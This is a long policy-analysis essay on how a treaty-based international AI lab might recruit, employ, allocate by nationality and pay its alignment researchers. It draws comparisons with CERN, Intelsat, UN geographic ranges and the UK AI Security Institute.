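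Because of these limits, Chinese membership in the treaty would not by itself let the lab recruit freely from China. Beijing could approve the researchers it wanted to send and refuse the others, and the lab could not tell whom it had missed. The limits may also have an effect Beijing doesn't want. The Straits Times notes that engineers with global ambitions may have to choose between staying home and going abroad earlier in their careers. A treaty lab might therefore find it easier to hire Chinese doctoral students than senior researchers, who would need permission to leave.

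Democracies might also use their citizens as leverage. MacAskill suggests that allies threaten to bar theirs from US-based AI projects. He thinks many such threats seem unlikely today but would become more plausible if governments believed AGI was close. The threat would probably be weaker than China's travel limits, because China can stop researchers before they leave, while a Dutch or Canadian government would have to recall people who already live in California, many of them with jobs, families and perhaps a second passport.

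A state that stayed outside the treaty could use the same tool against the lab after its founding, by forbidding its citizens to join. India is the obvious case under the nine-state plan, since people with first degrees from India made up 11% of researchers at US institutions in 2019, as many as from all of Europe.

### The security case for exclusion

The security worries behind nationality rules are serious. A lab with the world's most capable models would be a target for the largest intelligence services. They could attack its computers while recruiting agents at every level of its staff over several years, and AI Frontiers describes them as having a thousand or more people to devote to such operations. The article calls people the leakiest part of any security project.

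China's travel restrictions strengthen the case for nationality rules. A government that decides whether an engineer's wife and children may go abroad can pressure that engineer, however loyal they are to their employer. Good references and a clean record don't remove this risk, because it applies to honest people as much as to spies.

But this argument supports a rule about where someone's close relatives live, which is only loosely connected to citizenship. A passport rule would admit a naturalised American with parents in Shanghai and reject a Chinese citizen whose whole family has settled in Vancouver, even though the American may be easier to pressure.

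Published examples of theft are also weak evidence for nationality rules. Metz and Tan write that fears of Chinese nationals stealing secrets from American companies are "not unfounded". Their example is a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and stole details of its AI designs. They don't identify the hacker as an employee or as Chinese, so the case supports protecting computer systems more than it supports restricting who is hired.

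Sheehan takes the opposite side. He concedes in KrASIA that nobody can know what percentage of Chinese researchers engage in economic espionage, but he finds it very hard to imagine that the losses match their contribution, which he puts at a quarter to a third of American AI research. His argument is persuasive for the United States as a whole, where the benefits are spread over thousands of people and most thefts would involve one company's methods. It is weaker for a treaty lab, because one stolen copy of the world's most capable model could end the lab's lead, and no number of good papers by other staff would make up for that.

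A compromise would be to restrict access to the weights and leave the rest of the lab open to more nationalities. Sella Nevo, lead author of a RAND report on protecting model weights, told AI Frontiers that most work in AI laboratories doesn't require direct access to the weights of the full frontier model, and that the strictest protections would apply only to small groups. People who design tests or study how training data affect behaviour could often work outside those groups, but many interpretability researchers could not. The lab would then have the fewest candidates to choose from in interpretability, which may already be short of researchers.

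## Choosing who employs the researchers

Universities and institutes around the world employ most of the scientists who do research at CERN, and CERN provides the accelerator. A treaty lab could copy this arrangement, hire its own staff, borrow people from other employers, or pay AI companies to do the work. The choice affects how many researchers it can recruit, because some who would never resign from their current jobs might still work for the lab under another arrangement.

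Alignment researchers need a model's weights for interpretability work, but they usually need only a remote connection for behavioural testing. Remote access also carries some risk, because someone could use a model's outputs to build an imitation of it, as Ho and colleagues note. But the lab can limit and record queries, whereas it can't recall stolen weights.

### The laboratory's own staff

If the lab employs the researchers itself, it pays them, assigns their work and can dismiss them. They all follow one set of security rules, and no other employer has a claim on their time. This suits interpretability research well, because the lab can give vetted staff access to the model weights. Staff can also do behavioural testing, though they may find it awkward to report that their employer's main project is unsafe.

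In *CERN for AI*, an earlier version of the European proposal, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues plan for 3,000 staff and a single "talent hub". They also write that CERN employs some 70% of the world's leading particle physicists. If that figure is even roughly right, most of those physicists must work at CERN but be employed by other institutions. CERN is therefore poor evidence that a public laboratory can persuade most of a field to resign and join its staff.

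### Secondment

A seconded researcher moves to the lab for a fixed period while their employer keeps paying them. CERN's nearest equivalent is the cooperation associate. According to CERN's *EDH Pre-Registration form*, a CERN department head or group leader starts the registration and names the agreement that covers the person's work. The first contract can last up to three years. Visiting scientists, a separate category, get at most one year.

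Secondment could appeal to a company researcher who is curious about the lab but doesn't want to give up a good job. It works for behavioural testing. It also works for interpretability if the stay is long enough to justify vetting, which one year probably isn't.

The weakness of secondment is that researchers expect to return to their old employer. Their next promotion depends on that employer, which might want to know what the lab has found and may even have chosen them for that reason. MAGIC's non-compete clauses would rule out secondments from AI companies, because the researchers could not return to their old jobs.

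### CERN's users

CERN calls researchers who work on its experiments but have another employer "users". In 2016, CERN had over 2,500 employees, who built and ran the research facilities and helped with the experiments. It also had about 12,000 users, or nearly five for each employee, up from 7,494 users ten years earlier. CERN's (2025) country figures for the end of 2024 add up to 12,406 users.

About a third of these users worked in countries that were neither members nor associate members of CERN. The largest group, 2,101 people, worked at institutes in the United States, which is only an observer. Another 472 worked in China. A treaty lab that accepted users could therefore draw on researchers in countries that had refused to join, if its members allowed it.

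To register a user at CERN, the person's institute first joins an experiment and sets up a team for it. CERN's *Responsibilities of the Home Institution* (2017) requires the institute to appoint a team leader, subject to the agreement of the experiment's spokesperson. The team leader starts an online form between six months and one week before the newcomer arrives, and the newcomer adds a copy of their passport and a declaration signed by the institute. The declaration certifies that the person has a job, a student place, a grant or a pension, and that CERN will neither employ nor insure them.

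The team leader checks the form, enters how much of the year the person will spend at CERN, and marks whether they will be an author under the experiment's publication policy. CERN's Users Office then checks the record, and the newcomer visits the office to sign a contract of up to three years, without a background investigation at any of these steps.

People who need only the data can register as external participants. They get a computer account but no access to the site, and their team leader acts as guarantor. They must pass an online security course within five days to keep the account.

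CERN and the home institution share disciplinary power over users. Users must obey CERN's staff rules, and CERN's formal procedure for harassment complaints, which can end in disciplinary action, also covers them. According to the CERN Staff Association, an outside lawyer and two CERN colleagues hear disciplinary cases under a newer system. CERN can presumably end a user's access, but only the home institution can dismiss them.

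The large experiments at CERN are collaborations of institutes, not CERN departments. In ATLAS and CMS, the two biggest, each institute is responsible for building and maintaining particular parts of the detector, and groups from many institutes analyse the data. The institutes also share running costs. ALICE, another large experiment, counts its physicists and senior engineers in its maintenance and operations budget, so an institute that sends more of them presumably pays more.

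A treaty lab could divide its work in a similar way. Its own staff would train the models and run the data centres, while a team from one university ran the tests for deception and a team from another looked for ways around the safeguards. Because the lab wouldn't pay the university teams, they could criticise its models with less fear for their careers. They would also bring different assumptions, which is useful if researchers who trained together share the same blind spots.

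Saving money is a weaker reason for an AI lab to have users. Juijn and colleagues budget an average of €500,000 a year for each of their 3,000 staff, or €4.5 billion over three years. If the lab had CERN's ratio of staff to users, only about 520 of the 3,000 would be on its payroll, costing roughly €0.8 billion. The saving of €3.7 billion is only about 12% of the total budget of €31.5 billion, most of which goes on chips and buildings. CERN's model would actually save less than this, because many users spend only part of their time at CERN.

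Paying researchers through their home institutions also limits who will come. A university researcher keeps a university salary, which may be fine for someone who already accepts it but won't attract anyone from a leading company. In principle, a company could act as a home institution and keep paying its own researchers while they worked at the lab, but they would then have much the same divided loyalties as secondees.

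The user model fits behavioural testing very well, and CERN's external participants show how it could work remotely. It fits interpretability badly, because users would need to study the model's weights, which are the secret a treaty lab would most need to keep. Giving the weights to teams from hundreds of institutes would defeat most of the lab's security measures. CERN doesn't have this problem, since its accelerator can't be stolen and its experiments exist to publish their results. The treaty lab could let users study older models, which Ho and colleagues think may be enough for some interpretability work, or bring a few users on site under the same rules as staff.

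### The break with Russia

Users can also lose their place because of who employs them. In November 2024, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, CERN ended its cooperation with Russia, and researchers at Russian institutes lost access whatever their nationality or opinions. At the end of 2017, CERN counted 1,033 users at institutes in Russia and 24 in Belarus. Its list for the end of 2024 has no entry for either country.

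The 2024 list includes 305 users from the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), an intergovernmental laboratory in Dubna, near Moscow. CERN kept a separate agreement with JINR, so JINR's users could continue while colleagues at Russian national institutes could not. The 2017 list has no separate line for JINR and may have included its people under Russia. Some researchers had probably also left in the years after the invasion. CERN therefore cut off well under 1,033 people in November 2024.

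Physicists could also stay by changing employer. One who left a Moscow institute for a participating university in Germany could register again through that university's team leader. CERN's lists record only where users work at the time, so they don't show how many people did this.

A rule about employers affects different people from a rule about citizenship. CERN's *Users Statistics 2016* (2018) shows that about 26% of users, some 3,000 people, were not nationals of the country where their institute was located. Excluding a country's institutes removes the foreigners who work there but spares its citizens who work abroad, whom a citizenship rule would exclude. It also gives affected researchers a way to stay if they can find a new job.

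But a lab can lose whole teams of users on the same day. If CERN broke with the United States in the same way, it would lose about 17% of its users. A treaty lab that relied on users would face this risk every time two members quarrelled. It would be less likely to lose people on its own payroll, since their contracts wouldn't depend on an institute in their home country, though a government could still press its citizens to leave.

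### Dual appointments

Users and secondees come to the lab from elsewhere, which again raises Ho and colleagues' concern that an AI Safety Project would drain expertise from the companies building frontier models. Glass.ai counted 373 safety staff at four companies, so a project that took 100 researchers from those companies would remove more than a quarter of the total.

One proposed remedy is to let researchers keep a company post alongside a job or advisory role at the Project. This would help companies retain knowledge more than working time. To get the equivalent of 100 full-time researchers, the Project would need 200 people at half time, and the companies would still lose 100 people's worth of work. But they would keep 200 people who knew their systems and could bring back what they had learned at the Project.

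Ho and colleagues add that the problem may shrink if the practice of AI safety becomes separate from research and development. A company might then have a permanent staff that applied established safety methods, and could more easily lend out the people who invent new ones. The problem also largely disappears if the treaty lab has a monopoly, since the frontier models would be at the lab. But recruiting before the ban took effect would still weaken the companies.

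Dual appointments suit behavioural testing, but they make the access problem worse for interpretability, because a company that hesitates to show its weights to outsiders will hesitate even more if the outsider spends half the week working for a competitor. Dual appointees might have to study only their own company's models, or old ones. They would also have the most divided loyalties of all, since they would never fully leave either employer.

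### Contracting the work to companies

Intelsat, the model for MacAskill's plan, left both management and development to companies. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States created a private company, Comsat, in 1962 to help set up a global satellite system. Two years later, the US, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European states signed the interim agreements that founded Intelsat. A committee of members made the main decisions, Comsat managed the system for them, and other companies competed for contracts to develop the technology.

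The first satellite went up in April 1965, only eight months after the signing, partly because Comsat had ordered it before the agreements existed. But Comsat was not a neutral manager. Six of its 15 directors represented international carriers, six represented the general public, and the US president appointed three. The United States also began with 60.1% of Intelsat's votes. The partners accepted an American manager to get started, on the promise of renegotiating later. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the US share of votes at 40% and moved management to Intelsat itself by 1979.

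In his plan for Forethought, MacAskill gives Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples of possible contractors. The project would own the models they built. MacAskill doesn't discuss employment contracts, but the companies' researchers would presumably keep their present employer, salary and colleagues. Under his draft treaty, the members would renegotiate within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. If they waited until after AGI, the contractors would already have made most of the important staffing decisions.

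This is the easiest route for recruiting. The lab would get whole teams on the first day, whereas the earlier hiring example had only 41 researchers after five rounds. Safety researchers would stay next to the people building the models, which answers Ho and colleagues' worry. But the advantage applies only to companies that win contracts. If only one company won, researchers elsewhere would have to join it or give up frontier work, and some of them may have left that company because they distrusted its approach to safety.

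A contractor's interpretability team could work on the weights with little disruption if it didn't need the founders' approval to decrypt them. Under MacAskill's plan, the project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founding members, if technically feasible, and nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed (six if there are nine). Interpretability researchers need the weights every day, so the founders would have to give standing permission for research or leave the team with older models.

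Behavioural testing has a different problem, which is that a company might lose money or the contract if its own testers reported that a model was unsafe. The lab would need some testers of its own who were good enough to notice what the contractor had missed. Export rules might also keep information from the lab. Intelsat had trouble obtaining technical details of military satellite systems because American rules restricted what an international organisation could receive. A treaty lab's foreign staff could run into similar rules when they tried to check an American contractor's work.

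### Combining the forms

Strict security doesn't require the lab to employ everyone. CERN already makes contractors' personnel follow its working rules on site, and a treaty lab could write much tougher rules into its contracts. Who employs a person matters less than whether one organisation can supervise their work and whether they regularly go back to another employer. By these criteria, the lab's own staff are the best option, followed by contractors whose researchers work only on the project. Long secondments might be acceptable. Users and dual appointees should mostly have query access.

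A lab could reasonably begin by contracting with several companies, hire a smaller staff of its own to study the weights and check the contractors, and give outside testers access as users. This is more complicated than having one employer, and disputes over who may see what would be common. But fewer people would have to leave jobs they like, and neither the lab nor its contractors could fire the outside testers.

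| Form of employment | Who pays | Interpretability, which needs weights | Behavioural testing by query | Under strict security | Where loyalties divide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own staff | The lab | Good fit | Works, but staff judge their own employer | Survives | Lab and home country |
| Secondment | The sending employer | Possible for long stays | Works | Survives if stays are long and secondees don't return to a rival | Lab and the employer they will return to |
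| Users | The home institution | Mostly older models, or a few people on site | Very good fit, including remotely | Survives for query access only | Lab and home institution; a political break can remove whole teams |
| Dual appointment | Both employers, or as they agree | Mostly their own company's models, or older ones | Works | Survives for query access only | Two current employers |
| Contracted companies | The company, with project money | Good fit if the founders permit regular use of the weights | Needs independent checks | Survives if researchers work only on the project | Project and company profits |

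## Sharing posts among member states

A government that pays for a treaty lab will probably want some of its own citizens to work there. Part of its money then goes to them as salaries, and those who return after a few years bring back skills. The government also gets citizens who understand what the lab is building, which probably matters more for frontier AI than for a particle accelerator.

According to the United Nations' *Assessment of the system of desirable ranges* (2018), a state's target number of UN staff depended only on its budget contribution until 1962, when the General Assembly added membership and population. States still argue about how to share posts. UN Transcripts' *Fifth Committee, 22nd plenary meeting* (2026) covers a February 2026 debate on staffing in which the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, called equitable geographical representation a core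 principle, and the EU asked for proper use of the existing targets.

### Quotas, ranges, eligibility and contracts

A hard quota reserves a fixed number of posts for each state's nationals. If Japan has eight posts and only five good applicants, the lab must leave three posts empty or hire weaker applicants. With a target range, recruiters try to bring the number of staff from each state within the range but can still hire outside it.

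CERN's eligibility rule generally limits staff posts and fellowships to nationals of its member and associate member states, with some exceptions, but doesn't reserve a set number of posts for each state.

Industrial return divides contracts, rather than jobs, among member states. The European Space Agency (ESA) tries to give each member's companies a share of its contracts close to that member's share of contributions. It tracks this with a return coefficient, which is the share of contracts divided by the share of contributions. If a state pays 10% of the budget and its companies win 8% of the contracts, its coefficient is 0.8. ITER gets a similar result by having members contribute mostly parts that their own industries make. The EU covers about 45% of construction costs and the other six members about 9% each. Industrial return doesn't have to restrict who does the work, since an American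 contractor can employ a Canadian or a Chinese citizen.

### How the UN formula works

Article 101(3) of the UN Charter makes "the highest standards of efficiency, competence, and integrity" the paramount consideration in hiring. It also requires due regard for recruiting on as wide a geographical basis as possible. The Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency has nearly the same wording but adds due regard for members' contributions, and neither text reserves posts for any member state.

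The UN turns the Charter's second sentence into numbers with a formula:

midpoint = base × (40% ÷ number of members + 5% × share of population + 55% × share of budget)

The base is the number of posts that the system counts, rounded down to the nearest hundred, and was recently 5,100. The United States pays 22% of the regular budget, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), and has about 4% of the world's population. It gets about 11 posts for being a member, 11 for its population and 617 for its budget contribution. The total, 639, is the midpoint of its range, which extends 15% in each direction, from 543 to 734. The United Nations' *Composition of the Secretariat* (2025) lists the same range. Small states get a proportionally wider margin, so Kenya's range is 5 to 22.

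Staff numbers are often far from the targets. In October 2024 the United States, China and Japan, three of the largest contributors, were all well short. The United States had 435 staff in counted posts, China had 152 against a range of 413 to 558, and Japan had 84 against a range of 204 to 276. Kenya had 88, four times its upper limit, and Italy had 161 against an upper limit of 117. The reason for the shortfalls isn't clear from the figures, but good jobs at home may be part of it, and a treaty lab would have the same trouble with any country whose AI companies pay well.

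Recruiters often hire people from states whose staff numbers already exceed their target range. According to *geographical diversity*, a page of the UN's hiring manual, department heads pledge to fill at least half of the vacancies that count toward these ranges from states with too few staff or none. The UN's *Состав Секретариата* (2025) lists 104 outside recruits to such posts in 2024. About a third came from states with too few staff or none, while 28 came from states with too many. The UN treats its ranges as guidelines, and they cover only about one in eight of its staff.

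A change in which posts count can also suddenly increase a country's shortfall. In 2024 the UN raised the number of posts it counted from 3,813 to 5,127, and the American shortfall grew from 26 people to 113.

Members of a treaty lab will probably keep whatever formula they choose at the start. The UN has used the same weights since 1988, although its members have considered changing them many times. In 2018 the options included moving 5 or 15 percentage points from contributions to membership, and giving 27.5% to states that supply troops or police. The General Assembly now wants a review every five years, and in February 2026 a budget advisory committee was still asking for early consultation on the next one.

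### Dividing 400 research posts

MacAskill's Forethought draft treaty gives the United States 52% of the equity in the project and the eight other founders 15% between them. It reserves 10% for states in good standing, meaning those that agree not to train frontier models on their own, and lets other members buy the remaining 23% in stages. The draft does not guarantee members any jobs, but a government that paid for half the project might well ask for half the posts. If 400 research posts were divided by equity share, the United States would get 208, the other founders 60, states in good standing 40 and the buyers 92.

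Suppose the lab lists the 400 best candidates at US institutions, and their origins match the 2019 conference data. If country of first degree stands in for nationality, the list would include 124 Americans, 108 Chinese, 44 Indians and 124 others. Suppose also that China and India are in good standing but buy no equity. The draft divides half of the good-standing share equally among states and half by population, so China and India would get about four posts each.

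| Nationality | Posts | Candidates on the list | Hired | Turned away | Posts left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 208 | 124 | 124 | 0 | 84 |
| China | 4 | 108 | 4 | 104 | 0 |
| India | 4 | 44 | 4 | 40 | 0 |
| Other founders and other states in good standing | 92 | 124 | 92 | 32 | 0 |
| Buyers of equity | 92 | – | 0 | – | 92 |
| **Total** | **400** | **400** | **224** | **176** | **176** |

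Under a hard quota, the lab would turn away 176 of its first choices, most of them Chinese or Indian, and go further down its list to find 84 more Americans.

Even 224 is optimistic, because the fourth row combines many countries, and a French researcher can't take a post reserved for Japan. If the eight smaller founders split their 60 posts equally, New Zealand would need to find seven or eight excellent alignment researchers among about five million people. If 150 states shared the equal half of the good-standing posts, each would be entitled to about an eighth of a post, and many would have to pool their shares to send anyone.

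The 92 posts for buyers could make up much of the loss. Companies can buy equity too, and a company's share wouldn't obviously belong to any nationality. If the lab opened all 92 posts to everyone, it could hire 316 people from its original list. The total would be the same if China bought the whole 23%, since it would then have 96 posts for its 108 candidates, but the founders might not agree to sell it that much.

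Naturalisation could change the result more than any of this. If half of the foreign-educated candidates had become US citizens, as in the more generous of the earlier hypothetical cases, about 250 of the 400 would be Americans, and the lab would have to turn some of them away. The quota might therefore cause problems mainly with recent graduates.

Under the UN formula, if the nine founders took all 400 posts and equity counted as contribution, each would get almost 18 posts simply for being a member. The midpoint would be about 197 posts for the United States and 24 for New Zealand. The 40% weight for membership has a modest effect when 193 states share it, but with only nine it would give small members far more posts than they could sensibly fill.

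### What geographic balance does for an organisation

The General Assembly's first resolution on geographic balance, in 1947, gave two practical reasons for it. Balance would protect the UN's independence by avoiding the undue predominance of national practices, and it would improve the UN's performance by drawing on the technical competence of all its members.

UN staffing data offer only indirect evidence on performance. In 2024, candidates from underrepresented states were more likely than any other group to be selected for the posts they applied for. The Secretary-General took this as a sign that efforts to improve balance were working, but the selection rate alone doesn't show whether these candidates were strong or recruiters favoured them. Few people applied from states with no staff, so a lab that reserves posts for countries with hardly any alignment researchers may also get few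 applicants.

The UN's vacancies are also weak evidence against balancing posts among member states. The vacancy rate for posts that count toward this balance rose from 9.6% to 17.7% in 2024, mainly because of a cash shortage and limits on hiring. In 2017, the UN could have brought every state up to its target range by hiring 421 people, fewer than the number of posts then vacant or temporarily filled.

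Technical agencies use geographic targets too. The WHO adopted the UN's 40/55/5 formula, and the International Civil Aviation Organization's Council examines how recruitment decisions affect geographical representation (ICAO, 2025). Technical work can therefore coexist with such targets, but nearly every country has doctors and air traffic specialists, while alignment researchers are concentrated in a few places.

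A stronger reason to balance posts among a treaty lab's members is the risk that one of them secretly controls the model. MacAskill's draft lets the founders set constraints on the AI's values, for example to stop it from being loyal to any single country or person. They can vote for such a constraint, but somebody still has to check that the trained model follows it. If all the testers were American, the other founders would have to trust them. Those founders could be more confident if Japanese, German and Canadian researchers had also examined the model and could report their findings to every member.

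This argument is persuasive, but it doesn't require giving each state its share of all 400 posts. Putting a few capable people from several countries on the teams that look for hidden loyalties would provide most of the benefit. Ten extra Germans working on training methods would add little. The researchers looking for hidden loyalties might also notice failures that Americans would miss, such as safeguards that work in English but not in Korean.

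Balancing posts among states can also weaken researchers' independence. If governments choose the candidates and give them jobs when they return, researchers may feel that they work for their governments. They may pass on secrets or avoid criticising a model that their country wants to deploy. The UN's range system at least assigns no specific post to any state, and a treaty lab could go further by advertising posts openly and refusing government nominations. A government could still pressure its citizens after they were hired, and a small team with one person from each country might make that easier.

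### Softer rules

The lab could exempt research posts from the rules for sharing posts among members. The UN does this for language staff, whom it recruits through competitive examinations open to all nationals, however many UN staff their countries already have. An older WHO comparison found that every agency with a geographic requirement excluded language and general support posts from it. If the lab had 3,000 staff, as in the European plan, exempting 400 researchers would leave 2,600 posts for the members to share.

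The comparison with translators is imperfect, because an examination shows fairly well whether someone can translate. Testing whether someone will choose good research directions is much harder, so member states may suspect that "merit" means hiring friends of current staff. Selection panels with outside experts from several countries would help, though in a small field many of those experts will know the candidates.

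Members could also ask for national balance only in management. This would suit finance, security or legal departments, but it would be a mistake in research, because nationality rules would then apply to supervisors, the posts for which the lab would have the fewest choices. An older options paper from the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, included the option of weighting posts by salary instead of counting each one equally. This would have a similar drawback for an AI lab, because a highly paid researcher would use up more of a country's allocation than an administrator.

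National targets are easier to defend when they are counted over several years instead of one. If a tenth of the researchers leave each year, a country with seven or eight posts has a vacancy about every 16 months, so an annual target makes little sense. Over five years it would have about four vacancies, which is enough to correct an imbalance without rejecting an outstanding candidate because of one bad year. Longer periods also let a country's shortfall last longer, so the governments funding the project need some patience.

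The lab could focus mainly on balancing nationalities among junior staff, where good candidates are plentiful. The UN's young professionals programme is one of its main ways of hiring from countries with few or no UN staff. The programme supplied 35 of 128 outside recruits to counted posts in 2023 but only 16 of 104 in 2024, after the hiring limits. A treaty lab with a similar programme could train people from smaller members and promote the best of them later. It would need supervisors for the trainees, and these members would have to wait years for senior staff of their own.

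Governments might accept fewer jobs if they received more contracts. Data centres take up most of the budget in the European plan, so the lab could return far more money through construction and equipment than through researchers' salaries. MacAskill's draft partly does this by putting half of the computing capacity in the United States and half in other founding countries. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany also have industries essential to chipmaking. New Zealand has no such industry, so the lab can't make up for fewer jobs by buying advanced chips there. It could still build a data centre in New Zealand, which would harm the research teams much less than reserving posts they couldn't fill.

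## Setting pay against the market

Users and seconded researchers keep their home employer's pay, but a treaty lab must decide what to pay its own staff, and its member governments will want a say in that decision. At CERN, the Council of member states approved the current salaries and allowances in December 2025 on the advice of its Finance Committee, according to CERN's *Staff Rules and Regulations*. Governments usually compare such salaries with what they pay their own officials, and rarely with what companies pay.

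### How international organisations set pay

The UN follows the Noblemaire principle, under which it should match the best-paid national civil service so that it can recruit from every member state. In practice this has long meant matching the US federal service. The principle is named after the chairman of a League of Nations committee that proposed it in 1921.

A UN professional receives a base salary, which is the same everywhere, and a "post adjustment" that depends mainly on the local cost of living:

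net pay = net base salary × (1 + post adjustment ÷ 100)

A senior researcher might start at P-5, the highest UN grade below director. The *Salary scale for the Professional and higher categories* from ICSC, the commission that regulates UN pay, gives a net base salary of $103,165 for the first step of P-5 in 2026. In February, the post adjustment added 75.6% to base salary in New York and 93.8% in Switzerland, so this person would take home about $181,000 a year in New York or $200,000 in Switzerland.

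UN pay is strictly tied to the pay of American civil servants. In *Impact of the review of the Post Adjustment of New York* (Pagan, 2026), the commission's cost-of-living chief explains that living costs in New York justified a slightly larger adjustment, but the commission held it down to keep UN net pay no more than 17% above that of comparable US officials. It then reduced the indices for all other cities in proportion. If a treaty lab adopted this system, limits on US federal pay could lower the salaries of its researchers in Geneva.

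International officials generally pay no national income tax on their salaries. The UN deducts its own internal tax, which the net figures already reflect. The United States still taxes its citizens who work for the UN, and the UN reimburses them for it. Many of a treaty lab's best candidates would be American, so the lab would have to reimburse its American staff in the same way or persuade Congress to exempt them.

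CERN and ITER have their own pay scales. The table compares the grades closest to a senior researcher's, though the organisations define grades differently and the figures come from different years.

| Employer and grade | Yearly pay | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| UN in Switzerland, P-5, first step (2026) | $200,000 | Net |
| CERN, grade 7, minimum on entry (2025) | CHF 130,000 | Net |
| ITER, P-5, first step (2024) | €118,000 | Net |
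| EU agency, AD 12, first step (2025) | €175,000 | Before EU tax |

ITER also has a P-6 grade, which the UN scale lacks. Pay starts at €139,409, the same as for a first-level director. A treaty lab could use such a grade to promote a good researcher without making them a manager.

The EU row comes from Fusion for Energy's *Remuneration* (2025). Fusion for Energy manages Europe's contribution to ITER and is a Joint Undertaking, the legal form that Petropoulos and colleagues prefer for a European lab. They expect this form to allow the flexibility of a start-up, but Fusion for Energy pays on the standard EU grades, the highest of which starts at about €287,000 a year. The earlier European plan budgets much more, at €500,000 a head. Even if a good part of this is overheads, the plan seems to assume that the lab could pay many people outside the usual scale.

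Allowances help people with families. An AD 12 official with two children would receive roughly €19,000 a year in household and child allowances, before any help with school fees. CERN's *Pay, Benefits, and Support* describes similar benefits. Pensions can be generous too, because the UN calculates contributions on a separate scale that is much higher than take-home pay. For a junior professional at P-2, step 1, ICSC sets the pensionable amount at $126,663, more than twice the net base salary of $56,046. But these benefits are worth most to someone who stays for decades, and a single 28-year-old who plans to come for three years will care much more about cash.

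### What the companies pay

Company job advertisements usually give the salary but leave out the stock, which can be worth more. A typical grant vests over four years, so the employee earns it gradually and loses the unvested part on leaving. The Wall Street Journal reported that stock awards at OpenAI averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. A typical researcher may have received much less, since a few huge awards can raise an average.

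The pay figures reported during Meta's recruiting drive in the summer of 2025 were far larger, but few were confirmed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed on a podcast that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Lucas Beyer, who left OpenAI for Meta with two colleagues, publicly denied that they had received such bonuses. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, accepted about $250 million over four years. The Wall Street Journal reported that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, received an offer that might have reached $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta disputed this account.

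Beyer, Deitke and Tulloch are all known for building models, so their offers don't show much about what alignment researchers can earn. The best evidence for safety work, though weaker, comes from The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reprinted New York Times article. It says that many staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) walked away from multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, but doesn't name them or say how many worked on alignment. Still, it suggests that seven-figure packages are common among the people a treaty lab would approach, while nine-figure ones are rare and go mostly to people the lab needs less.

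### The British institute as a test

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the closest thing to a test of whether a government can hire top alignment researchers. It is part of a British ministry and has £360 million in public funding. *Misuse Red Team*, its advertisement for researchers who attack the safeguards of frontier models, gives a range of £65,000 to £145,000 for most offers. AISI was still recruiting on those terms in September 2026.

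The institute reaches these figures by adding a "technical allowance" to a civil service salary. At the highest level, the base salary is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. The employer also pays 28.97% of the base salary, about £21,600, into a pension. Because the allowance doesn't count towards the pension, the government saves about £20,000 a year compared with paying the whole £145,000 as salary.

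This ceiling hasn't changed for some time. An older advertisement, in IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*, offers the same £145,000 with a base of £68,770. The base has since risen by £5,835, and the allowance has fallen by the same amount. Company stock rose quickly over these years, so the institute's offer has become less competitive.

AISI's top salary for staff below its senior leaders, £145,000, leaves about £89,000 after British income tax and national insurance, or $119,000 at the exchange rate in The Indian Express. A P-5 in Britain would take home about $187,000 on the UN scale. So AISI has built its staff even though this top salary is worth much less than an ordinary international one. A treaty lab that paid UN rates free of tax would start from a better position.

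The AI Security Institute (AISI) has hired well. It has more than 100 technical staff from companies, universities and non-profit laboratories. Its former chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer until September 2026, had led OpenAI's governance team. Xander Davies, who runs the red team at 25, studied at Harvard and then joined AISI instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco.

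Flexible hiring rules helped AISI. British law normally requires fair and open competition for civil service posts, but the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how the commission approved exceptions for the institute. It first let the institute hire a small number of specialists, with limits on the type of role and the interviews, then monitored the results and raised the allowance. It has since extended this approach to other organisations. A treaty lab could ask its members for exceptions in the same gradual way, though the British ones cover how people are hired, not what they earn.

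Besides pay, AISI offers early access to several frontier models, plenty of computing power, opportunities to publish, and freedom from product deadlines. Its staff can also influence government policy more directly than company staff can. But according to The Indian Express, they don't receive information about how the leading models are trained. Irving says in *Reflections on AISI* that research requiring full access to the internals of the newest models still goes most smoothly at a company. He also regrets having once thought that most worthwhile safety research belonged at companies. He thinks company teams work within a fairly narrow range of strategies, and that independent groups might find others.

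The institute doesn't appear to publish a turnover rate, but its leadership has changed a lot. Adam Beaumont, from the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Oliver Ilott as director in 2025 (Transformer, *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). By November 2026, the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Irving left after about two years, for family reasons, to start a non-profit alignment organisation in the San Francisco Bay Area. Leung gave up her full-time posts because of personal circumstances but stayed on as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

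Neither Irving nor Leung gave money as a reason for leaving, and neither announced a move to a frontier company. Irving's case suggests that location can matter as much as salary, since a raise could not have solved the problem of London's distance from California. Stress may also cause departures. Kommersant, a Russian newspaper summarising a Financial Times report, says several AISI employees have gone on sick leave because of it.

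### Whether famous scientists bring others

In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, written for the Centre for Future Generations, Reddel and Pataki worry that a public project could easily lose the competition for talent. They recommend hiring inspirational scientists who can attract others. Their examples are Irving at the UK institute and Paul Christiano, another well-known alignment researcher, at its US counterpart.

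The two institutes then developed very differently. The American one, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets about $10 million a year. That is about an eighth of AISI's annual budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). If each researcher cost half a million dollars a year with overheads, the American budget would pay for 20 people and leave nothing for computing. A famous scientist can do little about that limit. AISI grew while Irving was there, but it also had money and early access to models, so its growth doesn't show how many people came because of him.

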